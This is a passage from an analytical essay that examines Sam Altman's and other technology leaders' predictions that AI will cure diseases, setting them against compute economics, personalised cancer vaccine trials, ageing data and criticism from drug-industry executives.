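Over the next year he talked more about computing power, or "compute". In March 2024 he predicted that it would be "the currency of the future", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. In his essay *The Intelligence Age*, published that September, he wrote that people had discovered an algorithm that could learn from any kind of data, and that, "to a shocking degree of precision", more computing power and data made it better at helping them solve hard problems. VentureBeat reported that the triumphs he had in mind were fixing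 the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics.

None of these is medical. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* mentions that he expected personal assistants, customised education and help with healthcare soon. Amodei's essay, with its long section on biology, came out less than three weeks later.

Altman gave a rough date for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* that he thought it possible "in a few thousand days" but said it might take longer. Three thousand days after his prediction would be December 2032. He also wanted computing power to become cheaper. Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reported his warning that if AI stayed scarce, wars could break out and AI could become a tool for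 rich people.

Altman made his first prominent promise about disease in answer to a question from Donald Trump. On 21 January 2025, he joined the heads of Oracle and SoftBank at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. In his short remarks he talked about jobs and building AGI in the United States. Trump then asked how AI would help against cancer and other diseases. The official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025), shows that Altman first suggested the other two might know more about it. He then said that "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate", and that people would be amazed at how quickly "we're curing this cancer and that one and heart disease".

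The interviewer raised the subject, as happened with Hassabis on *60 Minutes* three months later. Altman didn't say when the cures would come, and he left the details to Larry Ellison of Oracle, who described a cancer vaccine. "An unprecedented rate" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because medicine has cured so few major diseases that a handful of cures in one decade might set a record.

### Intelligence as the logarithm of resources

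Altman gave his most exact version of the argument a few weeks later. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, Altman wrote that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases". He had nothing more to say about disease in that essay, but he did set out the economics that he thinks will make such a world possible:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly computing power and data.
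- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
- The social and economic value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input grows tenfold. If we measure resources in electric power, going from 1 gigawatt to 10 makes AI one step smarter. The next step takes 100 gigawatts, and the one after that takes 1,000, about twice what the United States uses on average. On its own, the first observation is a reason to stop building fairly soon.

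Altman's third observation justifies the spending. If ten times the resources made AI only ten times as valuable, a huge data centre would be no better an investment than a small one. If value grows faster than that, each tenfold increase in spending more than pays for itself, and he sees no reason for the growth in investment to stop soon.

Good evidence supports the first two observations. Researchers have measured how a model's errors shrink as they add computing power and data, and the pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, though an error rate is not quite the same as intelligence. As evidence of falling costs, Altman points out that the price per token (a short piece of text) dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

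He gives no measurements for the third, and it could easily fail in medicine. A model that gets much better at choosing drug targets would be very valuable. But if each choice still takes a decade of trials to test, an even more intelligent model might add little during that decade. Amodei raised this question when he discussed returns to intelligence, but Altman's essay does not address it.

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy are "the fundamental limiters on human progress", and that with plenty of both, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". He defined the two as ideas and the ability to make them happen. He came close to denying that biology also limits progress, though neither intelligence nor energy would make a mouse age any faster.

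Altman mentions disease only in passing. He notes that people still die of it, and expects that those who now marvel at AI's diagnoses will soon wonder when it can develop the cures. His examples of possible discoveries by 2035 come from physics, space travel, materials and brain implants.

In the essay, he predicted that AI systems that can work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first prediction came true on time in mathematics. Biology needs the robots just as much as the insights, because its experiments involve handling cells.

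### Ten gigawatts

*Abundant Intelligence*, published on 23 September 2025, contains Altman's best-known sentence about disease: "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." He then suggested that the same 10 gigawatts might instead provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. If computing power stayed scarce, he argued, people would have to choose between the two, and nobody wanted to do that, so "let's go build". He proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, at which rate 10 gigawatts would take ten weeks.

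New York City uses about 10 gigawatts in the summer, according to Fortune (2025). Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell University, told the magazine that 10 gigawatts is more than the peak demand of either Switzerland or Portugal. The Texas grid typically runs at around 80 gigawatts.

Altman did not explain why curing cancer would take 10 gigawatts rather than 1 or 1,000. The number probably came from his construction plans. The day before the post, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia had announced plans for 10 gigawatts of data centres. Fortune also quotes the computer scientist Andrew Chien, who had watched OpenAI's ambitions grow from 5 gigawatts to 10, 15 and even 17 in a year and a half, although nothing in cancer research over that time suggested that a cure would need two or three times as much computing power.

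A gigawatt is also a poor unit for this purpose because it measures electricity, and the amount of AI work a gigawatt can power keeps rising. Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If power needs fell as fast, an AI that took 10 gigawatts to run in September 2025 would take 1 gigawatt a year later and 10 megawatts, the power of a small data centre, by September 2028. So if enough intelligence could solve cancer, waiting three years would be almost as good as building the 10 gigawatts.

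The Independent's *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer* reported Altman as claiming that AI "could be close to curing cancer". The headline implied that he had said when this could happen, but his sentence began with "maybe" and contained no date.

In the same post, Altman also called computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue" and promised to explain later in the year how OpenAI would pay for it. OpenAI therefore had commercial uses of computing power to consider, as well as curing cancer and teaching children. One week after the post, it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. Within days, Altman wrote that people were making far more videos than expected, many of them for very small audiences, and that the company would have to "somehow make money" from them.

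When people on X compared Sora with the promise about cancer, Altman replied that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that could do science, and that products like Sora helped pay for the computing. That is a reasonable answer for a business, but it also means that if OpenAI had 10 gigawatts of computing power, not all of it would be used for work on cancer.

### From a data centre to a patient

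Altman had acknowledged the limits of thinking in science a month before *Abundant Intelligence*. The interviewer Cleo Abram asked him when an AI that knew only the physics of 1899 would have come up with general relativity. He answered that for much of science it is probably "not enough to just think harder about data we have", according to The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025). He said researchers would have to build new instruments and run new experiments, which would slow progress because "the real world is slow and messy". McCarty made much the same point against Amodei.

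Later in the interview he imagined asking a future model, GPT-8, to cure a particular cancer. The model would read everything on the subject and list nine experiments for a laboratory technician to run. The user would wait two months for the cells to grow, then report the results. After one more experiment, the model would specify a molecule to make, which would work in mice and then in people before going to the FDA.

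This is the closest Altman has come to describing how AI would cure a disease, and its first half is quite realistic. It includes work for a technician and allows two months for the cells. But he covers the mouse studies and human trials in only a few words, and the molecule passes every test, which few real candidates do.

The table follows his argument one step at a time.

| Step | What Altman offers for it | What he leaves out |
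|---|---|---|
| More computing power makes AI more intelligent | Scaling trends that researchers have measured | Each further step costs ten times as much as the last |
| More intelligent AI makes discoveries | Rapid progress in mathematics | Biologists need months, not minutes, to check an idea |
| A discovery leads to a drug candidate | The GPT-8 story, with its nine experiments | How the model would know that a target matters in people as well as in cells |
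| The candidate works in patients | A story in which it does | The failure rate, and the years that trials take |
| Patients get the drug | A general hope that AI will be cheap and widely available | Who makes the drug and who pays for it |

His evidence is strongest at the top of the table and almost disappears towards the bottom. OpenAI's business is also at the top.

Altman made one prediction in the interview that people can check soon. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, had sent in a question about when a general-purpose language model would make a significant scientific discovery, excluding mathematics and specialized systems such as AlphaFold. Altman bet that most people would agree it had happened by late 2027. He thought the only thing missing was "the cognitive power of these models", which he measured by how long a problem would take an expert. Models had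 progressed from problems that take a few minutes to ones that take an hour and a half, and an important new theorem might take a thousand hours.

The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that he was right about the trajectory, but they cannot settle the bet because Collison had excluded mathematics. Hours of expert thought, though a good measure of how hard a theorem is to prove, are also a poor measure of how hard a drug is to develop, because most of the time it takes to develop a drug is spent waiting.

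### The reversal that wasn't

Altman kept making large promises about medicine until the summer of 2026. After he appeared on *The Tonight Show* in December 2025, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Could Cure Diseases* described his vision as an era when AI "eradicates major diseases", a much stronger claim than its headline. In May 2026 he told an interviewer that AI would help treat most diseases by 2035. This is the closest he has come to the dated predictions of Amodei and Hassabis, although "help treat" is much weaker than "cure". In June he broke ground on a data centre in Michigan and described it as a place where cancer would be cured and hundreds of millions of students could learn, the same two benefits as in *Abundant Intelligence*.

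Two months later, Altman seemed to change his position. On David Senra's podcast in August, he criticised people in AI who offer the world "a cure to all disease" and cheap goods in exchange for giving up its autonomy and power "in the name of safety". He called this "a terrible sales pitch" and imitated a ruler telling "dear peasants" to accept a cure for cancer and stop complaining. The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026), a satirical column, contrasted these remarks with his sentence about ten gigawatts and described an apparent U-turn on how soon AI would deliver health breakthroughs.

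But Altman had not said how soon the cures would come. He objected to the bargain, in which a few companies hold the power and everybody else gets the cures, and he could object to that even if he expected cancer to be cured next year. According to the column, his target was Amodei, who had posted the week before about curing cancer, and the phrase about safety fits that reading.

Altman had also expressed this view before, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reported that Altman said on the podcast that he wanted the industry to talk about personal freedom, and less about extinction and lost jobs.

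The column is right that he had been using much the same sales pitch himself. Anyone who heard him in Michigan in June could fairly have concluded that cancer was one of the main reasons for putting up the building. In August he stopped selling AI that way, but he did not withdraw any forecast.

Altman's forecast shrank in October, though hardly anyone called that a reversal. In an interview with Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, he said he hoped AI could identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within the next couple of years. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026) reports that he based this on AI's progress with difficult mathematics, and expected similar methods to produce new knowledge in biology, materials science and energy. He acknowledged that testing and FDA review would still take time, but thought the path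 after discovery could be improved without giving up the protection that safety tests provide. The report does not include details of how.

Altman finally accounted for clinical trials in this statement, and his prediction is far more modest than a world without disease. If AI found the candidate by October 2028 and it went straight into human trials, it would reach patients in 2038 at the median pace. Its chance of reaching them at all would be only about one in fifteen. In May he had expected AI to help treat most diseases by 2035. He could defend both statements if trials became much faster, or if most of the help came from better diagnosis and use of existing drugs.

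Insilico and other companies had AI-designed drugs in human trials before Altman gave the interview, so by one measure what he hoped for had already happened. But he presumably meant that a general-purpose model would find the treatment largely by reasoning, which would be new. OpenAI took a small step in that direction in November, when laboratory tests showed that proteins designed with help from its GPT-6 models attached to their targets.

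A second report of an interview with Berman made Altman sound like a sceptic. On 4 November, the Yemeni news agency Khabar published a story whose headline translates as "Sam Altman rejects AI companies' promises to cure cancer". According to the story, he disliked the usual answers about lower costs and medical miracles, because material comfort is no real gain if people lose the ability to make their own decisions. He also warned that a few companies or individuals could gain too much influence over millions of lives.

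This was probably the October conversation, reported two weeks later. The argument is the same as in August, and "rejects" is again stronger than what he said. If it was one interview, he both hoped for a treatment candidate and complained about promises of cures in it. Those positions are reasonably compatible, since someone who expects a first candidate in two years has good reason to be embarrassed by colleagues who promise the end of cancer.

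### Greg Brockman and death as a choice

One of those colleagues, OpenAI's co-founder and president Greg Brockman, told the *Wall Street Journal*'s WSJ Tech conference on the day the Khabar story appeared that cures for diseases had become "a trope in this field". But he expected "real delivery and real significant strides" in biology, health and curing diseases over the next 12 to 18 months, a period ending between November 2027 and May 2028. He also spoke of "death becoming a choice" and said "All of this is possible."

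The quotations come from TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026), which responds skeptically that people have been promising huge breakthroughs within 12 to 18 months ever since ChatGPT launched. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *IA poderá 'tornar a morte uma escolha', prevê cofundador da OpenAI* (2026), Brockman expected only the medical advances within a year and a half and thought conquering death would still take some time.

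Others combined the deadline with the boldest reading of his words. In Poland, Telepolis' *Już za momencik będziemy nieśmiertelni, czyli prezes OpenAI odleciał* said that AI would find a cure for all diseases in about 18 months. Brockman had promised "strides", a word so vague that almost any good year in medicine would satisfy it. One excellent trial result for a drug that used AI somewhere in its design would probably be enough.

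The word "delivery" is harder to explain because, at the usual pace of trials, a medicine that reaches patients by May 2028 will almost certainly be one that was already in trials when he spoke. AI could deliver other things by then, such as better diagnosis or a new use for an old drug. If he meant laboratory discoveries, he and Altman were making roughly the same forecast, though only Altman mentioned the FDA.

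Brockman's remark about death goes further than Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan, and Brockman gave no argument for it in the remarks news outlets reported.

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The non-profit that controls OpenAI has also committed money to curing diseases. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received a stake of about 26% in the business, then worth around $130 billion. It committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI, but did not say how much would go to each or set a deadline.

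The Foundation's first large round of grants, in late 2025, gave $40.5 million to about 200 American community organisations and was not meant for medical research. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on disease research and several other causes, including the effects of AI on jobs. Its first priorities in medicine were Alzheimer's disease, public health data and diseases with a high death toll.

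At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend what it has promised. Even if the whole billion went to medicine, it would be less than 1% of what the big drug companies spend on research each year. The Foundation could quickly increase its spending because it is very rich on paper, but its wealth is mainly OpenAI shares, so the money for curing disease depends on investors continuing to believe in the company.

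Stargate's backers planned to put $500 billion into data centres, twenty times what the Foundation committed to its two causes combined. That split makes sense if Altman is right that medicine mainly lacks intelligence. But the Foundation's own plans for disease started with building open health datasets and funding scientists, and data centres cannot provide either.

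## Other leaders: Chan and Zuckerberg, Ellison, Kurzweil, Musk and Huang

The OpenAI Foundation's first plans for fighting disease are open datasets and grants to scientists, an approach similar to one that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg announced almost ten years earlier. Chan is a former paediatrician, and her husband Zuckerberg runs Meta, then called Facebook. In September 2016 they pledged more than $3 billion towards a plan to "cure, prevent or manage all disease within our children's lifetime", according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg, Chan pledge US$3 billion to fight disease* (2016). The pledge predates the predictions of Amodei, Hassabis and Altman by years, and it is loosely worded because managing a disease counts as well as curing it.

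### What the 2016 pledge covered

In *Can We Cure All Diseases in Our Children’s Lifetime?*, Zuckerberg set the end of the century as the deadline. He meant that people would still get sick, but much less often, and that doctors would always be able to treat the problem or at least "manage it as a non-harmful condition". HIV in rich countries already comes close to that standard, and he listed it among medicine's successes. He also listed insulin for diabetes, which is a weaker example because diabetes still kills around two million people a year.

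Later in the same speech, when he asked for more public money for research, Zuckerberg himself stated the goal more boldly, as a world where "we can actually cure all disease in our children's lifetime". In Hassabis's case, headline writers turned a careful answer into a bold one.

His main evidence was that life expectancy had risen by about a quarter of a year each year for a century. If that continued, the average would reach about 100 by 2100. He inferred that medicine would by then have cured the diseases that stop most people from living that long. The arithmetic works for a rich country such as the United States, where 84 years of such gains would raise life expectancy from about 79 to 100. The inference about cures is weaker, because much of the past rise came from saving children, and people can also live longer if a disease starts later or progresses more slowly.

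### Shared tools and models of cells

The plan was more modest than the goal. Zuckerberg argued, much as Amodei did eight years later, that new tools come before most scientific breakthroughs. The microscope, for example, came before the treatment of many infections. But most research grants were for less than a few hundred thousand dollars, which might pay for part of a laboratory but not for a team of engineers to work on one instrument for a decade. Zuckerberg and Chan planned to pay for such teams and share the results with everyone.

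Chan and Zuckerberg set aside $600 million over ten years for the first Biohub, a research centre shared by three Californian universities. In *CZI Announces the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub*, Chan said it would build tools for heart disease, cancer, infectious disease and neurological disease. According to Zuckerberg's figures, these four groups caused 61% of all deaths, so the couple's initial focus covered "most diseases" when measured by deaths, although their promise extended to all diseases.

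One early project was a map of the body's cell types. Every cell carries nearly the same DNA but uses different parts of it, and researchers can see which parts by reading the RNA copies inside a single cell. The couple's organisation paid scientists to develop and share methods for this, then built simple software for labelling the results. Other laboratories began adding their own data. In *Biohub* (2026), an episode of the podcast *No Priors*, the founders recalled hearing critics call the project stamp collecting and having no good answer until large language models showed what a computer could learn from a huge amount of data.

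Biohub now wants to train a "virtual cell", the kind of simulation that Hassabis also hopes to build. It is working upwards from proteins to cells and then to whole systems such as the immune system. By June 2026 its protein model had predicted the structures of 1.1 billion proteins, over five times as many as AlphaFold's 200 million. Its researchers also used the model to design antibody-like molecules, made 96, and found that some attached tightly to their targets.

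Cells are harder to model because most of the data don't exist. Text for training a chatbot was already on the internet, whereas Biohub has to invent instruments before it can take many of the measurements it needs. McCarty identified this gap in his reply to Amodei. Filling it could help make drugs safer. A drug may damage the kidneys because kidney cells carry the same receptor as the diseased tissue, and a complete cell atlas could reveal the shared receptor before anyone took the drug. Predicting whether a drug will work would be more valuable, because more candidates fail for lack of effect than for safety problems, but a model of one cell may not be enough for that.

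### A shorter deadline without a new date

In November 2025, Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg made Biohub their main philanthropic effort. *Mark Zuckerberg, Priscilla Chan shift philanthropy focus* (Ortutay, 2025) noted that they had also funded education and local causes over the previous decade. In *An update from our founders*, the couple wrote that their goal had been to help scientists "cure or prevent all diseases this century", and that AI might make this possible "much sooner". Their original pledge also included managing disease, and the goal is a good deal harder without that option.

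Biohub (2025) announced that it would expand its computing tenfold, to 10,000 AI chips, by 2028. It also said that "decades of discoveries in months" might eventually become possible. Even two decades of discoveries in twelve months would be twice Amodei's tenfold speed-up, though Biohub presented this only as an eventual possibility.

In Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025), Chan said she and Zuckerberg were "intentionally not choosing" a disease because they wanted to make every scientist better. This approach makes sense for the thousands of rare diseases that no large funder would pick, but it leaves outsiders with no particular patients whose health they could check.

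On the podcast in June 2026, Zuckerberg said he had once thought the end of the century was a stretch but now found it "too conservative". He gave no new date, saying only that he was optimistic it would be "much sooner", which could mean 2040 or 2080. He added that solving one health problem tends to expose others. He also insisted that Biohub would not cure the diseases itself, since its job is to speed up other people's work. Chan was less sure how faster science would reach patients, and said that clinical research would have to change.

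The money has grown, though less than the headlines suggest. In October 2026, Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) put the total for its open-data project at $1.8 billion:

| Source | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | Announced in April 2026; $100 million of it goes to outside researchers |
| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million | Laboratory work and computing over five years |
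| National Institutes of Health | More than $500 million | Datasets from research the government has already paid for |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | New tools and data |

About $800 million of the funding was new that day, and the rest was past federal spending and Biohub's earlier commitment. The data could still be worth more than the money. Hassabis's two organisations are helping to pay for an open resource that their competitors will be able to use, which suggests they too regard missing data as a serious obstacle.

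### Ellison's vaccine in 48 hours

Chan has spoken of designing a drug for one patient. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, had described something similar at the White House in January 2025, when he and Altman helped to launch the Stargate data-centre project. Donald Trump asked Altman about cancer, and Ellison asked to step in after Altman answered. In the official transcript, filed under Trump, Ellison first describes a blood test that uses AI to find fragments of tumours. Doctors would then sequence the tumour's genes and design a vaccine for that one patient. Robots could make the vaccine, "again, using AI", in "about 48 hours".

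He gave no date for any of this and called it "the promise of AI and the promise of the future". He first described 48 hours as the time needed to make the vaccine, but a sentence later he asked listeners to imagine having it "available in 48 hours".

Feldman (2026) explains in *What Is a Personalized Cancer Vaccine?* that these vaccines, unlike a measles jab, treat people who already have cancer, usually after surgery, to stop it coming back. Cells display small pieces of their proteins on the surface, where immune cells inspect them. A tumour's mutations produce altered pieces, called neoantigens, that healthy cells lack. The vaccine contains mRNA, temporary genetic instructions that make the patient's own cells produce some of those altered pieces. This trains the immune system to attack anything that carries them.

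Switzerland Omics' *Designing a patient-specific mRNA cancer vaccine* (2026) describes how to get from a biopsy to the finished sequence. The table adds the manufacturing steps and approximate times.

| Step | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A surgeon removes tumour tissue and a nurse takes blood for comparison | A day, plus shipping |
| Sequencing | A laboratory reads the tumour's DNA and RNA and the patient's normal DNA | Days |
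| Choosing targets | Software finds the mutations and ranks the pieces that immune cells are most likely to notice | Hours |
| Making a DNA template | Technicians copy the chosen sequence into DNA, often by growing it in bacteria | Weeks with bacteria; less with newer methods |
| Making the mRNA | Enzymes copy the template, and machines wrap the mRNA in fat particles | Hours to days |
| Testing and delivery | Staff check the batch for purity and germs, then ship it | Days to weeks |

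Ellison's figure is believable for the mRNA step. AI helps most with choosing targets, which was already one of the quickest steps. The usual bottleneck is the DNA template, because growing DNA in bacteria can take weeks or even months, according to The Medicine Maker. Some patients never reach these steps because their samples can't be sequenced. In an early trial of a similar vaccine from BioNTech and Genentech, laboratories sequenced samples from 473 of 548 patients. In most of the other cases, the tissue contained too little tumour or usable genetic material.

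Moderna, which has the most advanced vaccine of this kind, now needs about six weeks from taking the sample to giving the first dose, according to BioSpace's *Companies Confront Challenge of Making Bespoke mRNA Therapies Fast*. In 2019 it needed 50 to 60 days. Moderna uses AI to schedule thousands of separate batches in its factory, but the company would have to work about 20 times faster to meet Ellison's deadline.

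### What the vaccine trials found

Moderna and its partner Merck published the first successful phase 3 results for a personalised mRNA cancer vaccine in October 2026. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that the trial included 1,137 people whose melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, surgeons had completely removed. All received Keytruda, a drug that helps immune cells attack tumours. Two-thirds also received the vaccine, which carried up to 34 neoantigens from the patient's tumour, and the rest received a placebo.

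After two years, 82.2% of the vaccinated patients were alive and free of cancer, compared with 70.0% of the others, so the vaccine spared about one patient in eight a relapse or death in that time. The risk of relapse or death at any given moment was 42% lower, with a plausible range of 25% to 55%. Severe side effects were only slightly more common than with Keytruda alone. The researchers could not yet say whether vaccinated patients live longer.

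An earlier trial with 157 patients, whose melanomas were on average more advanced, has run longer. After five years, 68.8% of the vaccinated patients remained free of recurrence, compared with 49.1% of the others, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Five-Year KEYNOTE-942 Results Show Durable Benefit With Intismeran Plus Pembrolizumab*. The treatment lasts about a year, so patients who never relapse have been cured in the strict sense, though surgery and Keytruda would have cured many of them anyway. The vaccine seems to raise the odds of a cure, which is a real achievement but less than Ellison's listeners may have expected.

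The larger trial also shows that a 48-hour factory would have changed little for these patients. They received up to nine doses, three weeks apart, and for the first six months the two groups relapsed at almost the same rate. After that, among patients still free of cancer, the risk of relapse was 58% lower in the vaccinated group. Training an immune system took months, and saving five or six weeks at the start might matter more to someone with a fast-growing tumour. Testing the vaccine took much longer. Moderna was already presenting data on it in 2019, seven years before the phase 3 results, and it was still experimental when *A Personalized Cancer Vaccine Lowers Melanoma Recurrence by 42%* (Park, 2026) reported them.

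Gardner (2026), in *Moderna, Merck shares fall on eagerly anticipated cancer vaccine results*, thought the vaccine had performed as well as promised, but Steinzor reported that the main result was at the low end of what investors expected and that Moderna's shares fell 21%. Analysts at one bank asked whether giving immunotherapy before surgery might work about as well for less money. Another bank warned against assuming that the result would carry over to other cancers. That caution has a biological basis, since sunlight leaves melanomas with unusually many mutations, and therefore many possible targets, while many other tumours have far fewer. Merck and Moderna are running three phase 3 trials in lung cancer, which will be a better guide to how much of Ellison's promise applies beyond skin cancer.

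Blood tests like Ellison's also tend to miss the cancers that would be easiest to cure, because small, early tumours shed very little DNA. Even with a perfect test, the vaccine's designers would usually still need a piece of the tumour.

### Kurzweil and a year for every year

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who works at Google, predicts longer life rather than the cure of any particular disease. He made the forecast in his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and has repeated it in interviews and lectures. He argues that medical progress now gives people back a few months of life for each year they live. He expects people who look after their health to get back the whole year in the early 2030s, and more than a year after that. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he put the date at about 2032. This is the "escape velocity" that Amodei mentions, but Kurzweil expects it within a few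 years and without lifespans doubling first.

Kurzweil argues that information technology improves exponentially and that medicine is becoming an information technology as researchers replace slow experiments with simulations. He often cites Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, whose sequence the company finalized in two days. But the vaccine then spent most of a year in trials, which was exceptionally fast, so the example has the same weakness as Ellison's 48-hour figure.

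Kurzweil's figure of a few months a year is close to Zuckerberg's quarter of a year, so they disagree about what happens next. Kurzweil has said that a person's chance of dying would stop rising with age. An adult's risk of death rises by about 9% a year. To cancel that out, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by about 8% a year. Cancer death rates, one of medicine's successes, have been falling by about 2% a year.

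There is no sign of such a change in recent national figures. Life expectancy in the United States was 78.9 years in 2014 and 79.0 in 2024, a gain of about a month, though drug overdoses and the pandemic account for much of the stagnation. Kurzweil could reply that an exponential trend looks flat until shortly before it takes off. That is possible, but the argument would need some sign of a treatment that slows ageing. He could also reply that he was talking about diligent people, not the average American, but nobody publishes separate death rates for diligent people, so this would make the forecast harder to test.

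### Musk on ageing and Huang on engineering

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has speculated that ageing can be solved but gave no date. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that he had spent little time on ageing but thought it a very solvable problem, with a cause that would look obvious once found. He said he had never seen a person with an old left arm and a young right arm, so some kind of clock must keep the body's cells in step. This is a fair observation about arms, but other parts of the body are less well synchronised. The ovaries stop working around the age of 50, and the thymus, where some immune cells mature, starts shrinking in childhood. Musk's company Neuralink makes brain implants that let paralysed people control a computer, which helps with a disability without curing its cause.

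Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2024, he said that if he were choosing a subject again, he would study human biology. He disliked the phrase "drug discovery" because it suggests that researchers stumble upon medicines, whereas engineers deliberately make computers better every year. He hoped biology would become engineering too. Chan drew almost the same contrast on the podcast in 2026.

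Eroom's law is the obvious objection, since drug research grew steadily more expensive during the decades when chips improved fastest. Biologists, unlike engineers, also have to work out how a system that nobody designed works. But Huang promised no cure and set no deadline, and his business hardly depends on either. Nvidia is supplying computing help and software to Biohub's data project.

### A tool, a treatment, a cure or a longer life

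Sorted by what they offer patients, the claims look less alike than their shared optimism suggests.

| Promise | Who made it | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Chan and Zuckerberg | None for the tools themselves | Working protein models; the virtual cell still lacks data |
| A tool | Huang | None | Nvidia sells the computing; biology remains mostly experimental |
| A treatment | Ellison | None | One personalised vaccine has succeeded in phase 3, and takes about six weeks to make |
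| Cure, prevention or management | Chan and Zuckerberg, who expect others to do the work | 2100, then "much sooner" | Too early to judge |
| Longer life | Kurzweil | Early 2030s | No sign of it in national death rates |
| Longer life | Musk | None | No treatment has been shown to slow ageing in people |

Nobody in the table has promised to cure a named disease by a given year. Chan and Zuckerberg come closest, but their goal is to cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. Only Kurzweil has given a deadline within the next ten years. If he is right, a health-conscious 66-year-old in 2033 should have at least as many years left to live as a health-conscious 65-year-old had in 2032.

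## How drug makers and doctors answered in 2026, and the dispute over clinical trials

Most of the drug-company heads and doctors who answered these predictions in 2026 expect AI to improve medicine, and many already use it. They objected mainly to the deadline, because they think biologists still understand little of the human body, human trials take years, and "cancer" and "mental illness" each cover many diseases. Amodei thinks trials of a really effective drug could take about a year, and his deadline largely depends on that being true.

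### The executives and doctors who objected

In early November 2026, a few days before Amodei's investor video came out, the *Wall Street Journal* reported what several drug executives thought of the promises. The bluntest was Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex, which makes the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor. He called the idea that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years "complete BS". Vertex had tried out about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 drug compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own, according to *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026).

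Those numbers don't match any of the main predictions by Amodei, Hassabis or Altman. 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026), a machine-written Chinese article, says Leiden was answering Amodei's a little more modest claim in September that curing most diseases in five to ten years was possible.

Leiden's experience is good evidence against any company that offers AI as a replacement for drug research, but weaker evidence about the next ten years. Neither article dates the tests, and the AI systems of even two years earlier were far less capable than those of late 2026. Expecting AI to produce a drug "on its own" is also a hard standard, since no chemist could produce a working drug from a database without a laboratory and patients.

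Two other executives in the *Journal*'s report were more polite. 东方财富网's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026) reports that Pascal Soriot, the head of AstraZeneca, said diseases and biology are complicated and it may be a bit early to announce that AI will cure cancer. George Yancopoulos, the president and chief scientist of Regeneron, said AI would not miraculously appear and tell researchers what to do, or turn 15 years of work into five.

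Doctors joined the criticism after the video. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in medicine, posted that curing all these diseases in ten years was "impossible", but added that he was "very optimistic" about what AI would do for health. Marcus reproduced the post along with a dozen others. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* calls Topol a self-described Hassabis "superfan". *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, also used the word "impossible". Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, wrote that the outcome would be amazing, but added, "I think it's not likely".

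The most awkward critic for Amodei was Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. Stenlund (2026) reported in *Novartis vd*, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading, that Narasimhan had told the *Financial Times* that AI would probably not cure cancer within five to ten years. Narasimhan presumably knows Anthropic's plans better than the other critics do, and he had no obvious reason to disparage the company.

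The other executives do have a possible motive, because AI companies are beginning to compete with them. But drug makers are also partners and customers of those companies, so their executives evidently don't think AI is useless. Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi all work with OpenAI or Anthropic, and Lilly and Nvidia plan to spend up to $1 billion over five years on AI and robots for drug discovery.

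### How much of biology is still unknown

Ricks had explained his doubts on a podcast in March, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*. He said that general language models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they learn from human language. AI could predict the structure of a protein, but he estimated that this was perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery. Even with AI, he thought, people were "like a toddler in the language of biology". His estimate has held up better than his remark about language models, since by November OpenAI's general models were helping to design proteins that attached to their targets.

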